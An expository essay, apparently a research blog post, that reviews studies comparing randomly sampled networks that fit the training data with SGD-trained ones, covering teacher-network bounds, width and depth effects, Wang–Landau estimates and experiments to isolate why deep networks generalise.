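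Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, changed the architecture. They could reproduce the guess-and-check results with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but not with an architecture they designed to have no preference for simple functions. Because the sampling method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the architecture makes a difference. It doesn't show that the architecture is enough to explain the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent.

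Linear regression is a case where random fits do badly. Each function has exactly one weight setting. If we draw d weights from a Gaussian with variance s² and keep only the draws that fit n independent examples, each remaining draw is the least-norm solution plus random noise in the d − n directions that the data don't constrain. For inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1, this noise adds (d − n)s² to the expected squared error. Gradient descent from zero finds the least-norm solution without the noise. The average of many random fits approaches the same solution, but a single random fit can be far from it.

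### If a narrow network can do the task

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses the redundancy of networks to prove that random networks that fit the training data typically generalise. The proof assumes that some narrow network, called the teacher, labels every possible input correctly. If a random draw of a wider network's weights has probability p of computing the same function as the teacher, guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p guesses on average, because that function fits any training set.

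We can imagine drawing all these guesses before seeing the data. A guess with a test error above ε gets n independent training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any of 1/p bad guesses passes the check is therefore below e^(−εn)/p. It becomes small once n is well above

log(1/p)/ε.

We can bound p from below by counting the weights that must take particular values. Suppose the networks have one hidden layer and no biases, and each weight has Q possible values, including zero. A network with m hidden neurons computes the same function as a teacher with k if k of its neurons copy the teacher's and the others have output weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can take any value, so with d inputs this fixes dk + m weights, and p is at least Q^−(dk + m).

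For 100 inputs, a teacher with 5 neurons, a network with 1,000 neurons and four possible values per weight, the full theorem guarantees a test error below 10% with probability 95% given about 21,000 examples. A bound that counts all the wide network's weights requires about 1.4 million examples.

The theorem assumes that the teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for the bound to match the test error of practical networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet-18, which has an error of about 30%, the teacher could have only an eighth as many channels in each layer as the network itself, or about 241,000 weights. For ResNet-50, it could have only a twentieth as many channels, or about 159,000 weights. Nobody has shown that such teachers exist, and Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network had reached zero test error even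 on MNIST.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. An exact copy of the teacher then has probability zero, so they count near copies. Strongly negative biases keep the outputs of unused neurons at zero, so the weights leaving those neurons can take any value. If 10 neurons in each layer of 1,000 copy the teacher, 99% of the weights between hidden layers remain free.

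Madhow and Wang also allow a fixed fraction ε of the training labels to be wrong, in which case their upper bound on the error is of order Wε, where W is the width. For W = 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, Wε is 10, so the bound is useless for wide networks unless wrong labels are very rare. They concede that choosing a random fit is an unrealistic learning rule, but they study it to isolate the contribution of the architecture. Their theorem does not show whether gradient descent reaches a typical fit or one that generalises unusually well.

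### A fairer test of gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that drawing the weights between −1 and 1 had put SGD at a disadvantage in the earlier comparison. Such weights make LeNet's outputs large, so the loss is close to zero as soon as SGD gets the training labels right, and the gradient is then too small to move the weights much further. With each method, they produced 2,000 networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

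| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer of this ReLU network by a positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged.

In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already classified every training example correctly, but further training raised the test accuracy of almost all of them. The architecture, the training examples and the training accuracy were the same before and after, so gradient training caused the improvement.

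How much we credit gradient training depends on how we measure its contribution. Random guessing between two classes is right half the time. Guess-and-check gains about 33 percentage points over that, and SGD gains another 13.5, which makes the architecture look more important. But SGD also cuts the error from 17.2% to 3.7%, removing nearly four fifths of the mistakes that random fits make. There is no unique way to divide the credit, because the effect of gradient training depends on the architecture.

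### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, still with at most 32 training examples. Increasing the width improved the networks trained by SGD and enlarged their margins. It hardly changed the accuracy of guess-and-check or the probability that a random network fits the data. Increasing the depth made guess-and-check worse and left SGD either worse or unchanged. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

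Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess-and-check improves with width. Peleg and Hein attribute this to how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the loss, dividing the network's output by the product of its layers' norms. That product can change with width even when the function hardly does. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of the network's steepest slope, accuracy within a given range of loss fell with width. Average accuracy over all the guessed networks is the better measure here because it needs no rescaling.

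In the small example with weights of −1, 0 and 1, guess-and-check generalises worse when the network is wider. With two neurons, 71% of the weight settings that fit the training point compute max(0, x), but with ten neurons only 27% do. The extra neurons give the function random slopes for negative x, where there are no data. Both networks output almost exactly 0 at x = −1 when trained by gradient descent from tiny weights, because neurons that respond only to negative inputs have no gradient at the training point and so keep their tiny weights.

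*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that width has a similar effect in matrix factorisation, the model in which norms fail to describe gradient training. Guess-and-check generalises worse as the factors get wider, and in some cases it is provably worse than gradient descent. Greater depth makes guess-and-check generalise better.

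To see why, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix is missing its top-left entry, its off-diagonal entries are 2 and its bottom-right entry is 1. If the true matrix has rank 1, the missing entry is 4. In a product of two random factors, each entry is a sum with as many terms as the width. As the width grows, the four entries become independent Gaussian numbers, so the three known entries contain no information about the missing one.

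When we multiply many random 2 × 2 matrices with Gaussian entries, each further factor on average roughly halves the ratio of the product's smaller singular value to its larger one. After 30 factors, the ratio is typically around a billionth. Nearly every such product is therefore close to rank 1, and one that also fits the known entries must have a value close to 4 in the missing position.

Depth helped random fits in the matrix problem but harmed them in Peleg and Hein's image experiments. In the matrix problem, depth creates a preference for low rank, and low rank determines the missing entries. If the true value of the missing entry were 0, the same preference would give the wrong answer.

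### More training data

Experiments with at most 32 examples may not be a good guide to ordinary training. Pakman and colleagues tried to estimate what guess-and-check would do with 30, 300 and 600 examples from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They used three convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights and restricted each weight to −1 or 1.

Guessing is impractical at this size, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and is more likely to accept a move to a combination with a lower current estimate. After each step, the algorithm raises its estimate for the walk's current combination. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional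 to the true counts.

The number of networks that fit every training example fell steeply on both sides of the most common test accuracy, so one chosen from them at random would almost certainly have close to that accuracy. Gradient training's advantage over this accuracy generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as the amount of data increases.

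This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of another 2026 study, by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets. As Pakman and colleagues describe it, the most common networks with low training loss often predicted at least as well as carefully trained ones, although in one example this did not hold for wide enough networks. The trend still needs testing at a larger scale. Even 600 examples are only 1% of MNIST's training set, and networks with weights of −1 and 1 may behave differently from ordinary ones.

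### Changing the optimiser

A less drastic experiment keeps gradient descent but removes the randomness of SGD, which comes from using a different small batch of examples at each step. In 2022, Jonas Geiping and colleagues found that gradient descent on the whole training set could match SGD on CIFAR-10 once they added explicit regularisation. So the randomness isn't necessary for good test accuracy. But the experiment replaced one source of regularisation with another and kept the gradients, so it doesn't show that regularisation is unnecessary or that a method without gradients would do as well.

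*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 13 training methods, two of which didn't use gradient steps, on a larger convolutional network, VGG13. Every method generalised far better than a linear model, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on the details of the optimiser. A linear model is a weak baseline, though, and the methods' results differed.

The same work also deliberately produced bad minima by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the regions around these minima had much smaller volumes than the regions that ordinary training finds. This agrees with the volume hypothesis. But *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also finds that the relation between volume and test accuracy is noisy and depends on the size of the training set. In addition, guess-and-check depends on the total volume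 of all good solutions, which is different from the volume around one solution.

### Do soft preferences remove the puzzle?

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that there is less to explain than people think. A model that can represent almost any function can still generalise if it has a soft preference for simple functions, so that it fits a complicated one only when the data require it. Linear models with such preferences can also fit noise and still predict well, so this behaviour isn't unique to deep networks.

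A classical bound makes the argument precise. Before seeing the data, give each function h in a countable set a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the set satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of functions in the set. With n = 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with P(h) = 2^(−1,000) has a test error at most 7.6 percentage points above its training error. For P(h) = 2^(−10,000), the gap is at most 24 points. A model that can fit random labels can therefore still have a good guarantee on real labels, if some function with a high P(h) fits the real labels. Random labels almost always require a function with a tiny P(h), which makes the bound useless.

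I find this convincing as an answer to the claim that overparameterised models contradict statistical theory. It is less useful for finding the cause of generalisation. The bound applies to any simple function that fits the data, but it doesn't explain why training finds one. The preference for simple functions could come from the architecture, the starting weights or gradient descent, and the bound's formula is the same in each case.

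The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* objects more broadly to explanations based on bounds. A bound is a mathematical truth that we check by reading the proof, whereas a scientific explanation should make predictions that experiments could refute. Experiments like those of Zhang and Louis can test a bound's predictions, but most bounds do badly in these tests.

Pakman and colleagues raise a similar problem for the volume hypothesis. Whether a fit generalises depends on the test data, so "most fits generalise" comes close to restating what we wanted to explain. They think simplicity is a better starting point, because we can measure which functions random weights favour without test data. We then still have to explain why simple functions suit the task.

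### Which experiments would identify the cause?

On a common account in the philosophy of science, one factor causes another if changing the first, while holding the other relevant factors fixed, would change the second. This suggests that an idealised model can distort many things and still explain a real system, as long as it keeps the factors that make a difference to the result.

Infinite width is a harmless idealisation if widening the real network further hardly changes its predictions, but not if the limit also keeps the network's features fixed during training and the real network predicts well because its features change. Random sampling is also an idealisation, and it leaves out something important in Peleg and Hein's experiments, because greater width improves generalisation in networks trained with SGD but not in randomly sampled networks that fit the training data.

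For a particular regulariser, such as one that favours a large margin, at least three experiments would help.

- Change the training so that the regulariser has less influence, while keeping the architecture, the data and the training accuracy the same. The test error should rise.
- Choose at random among fits that score equally well on the regulariser. They should predict about as well as trained networks.
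- Change the score without changing the function. Rescaling a ReLU network's layers can alter the sum of squared weights but none of the predictions, so that sum can't be what directly determines the test error.

Comparing SGD with guess-and-check at equal rescaled loss is close to the second experiment. If the margin accounted for all of SGD's advantage, the two methods should be equally accurate. Chiang and colleagues found that they roughly were, but with poor starting weights for SGD. Peleg and Hein stopped well-initialised SGD after one epoch, when its losses were similar to those of guessed networks, and SGD was still more accurate. So the margin, at least as they measured it, doesn't account for the whole advantage.

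An experiment that removes a bias can also miss a real cause, because another bias may be enough to produce the same result. If guess-and-check matched SGD on a large dataset, this would show that networks can generalise without the bias of gradient training, but not that the bias plays no part in the networks that gradient descent trains. To test that, we would also have to weaken the architecture's preference for simple functions, for example by using Teney and colleagues' unbiased architecture, and see how well networks trained by gradient descent still generalise.
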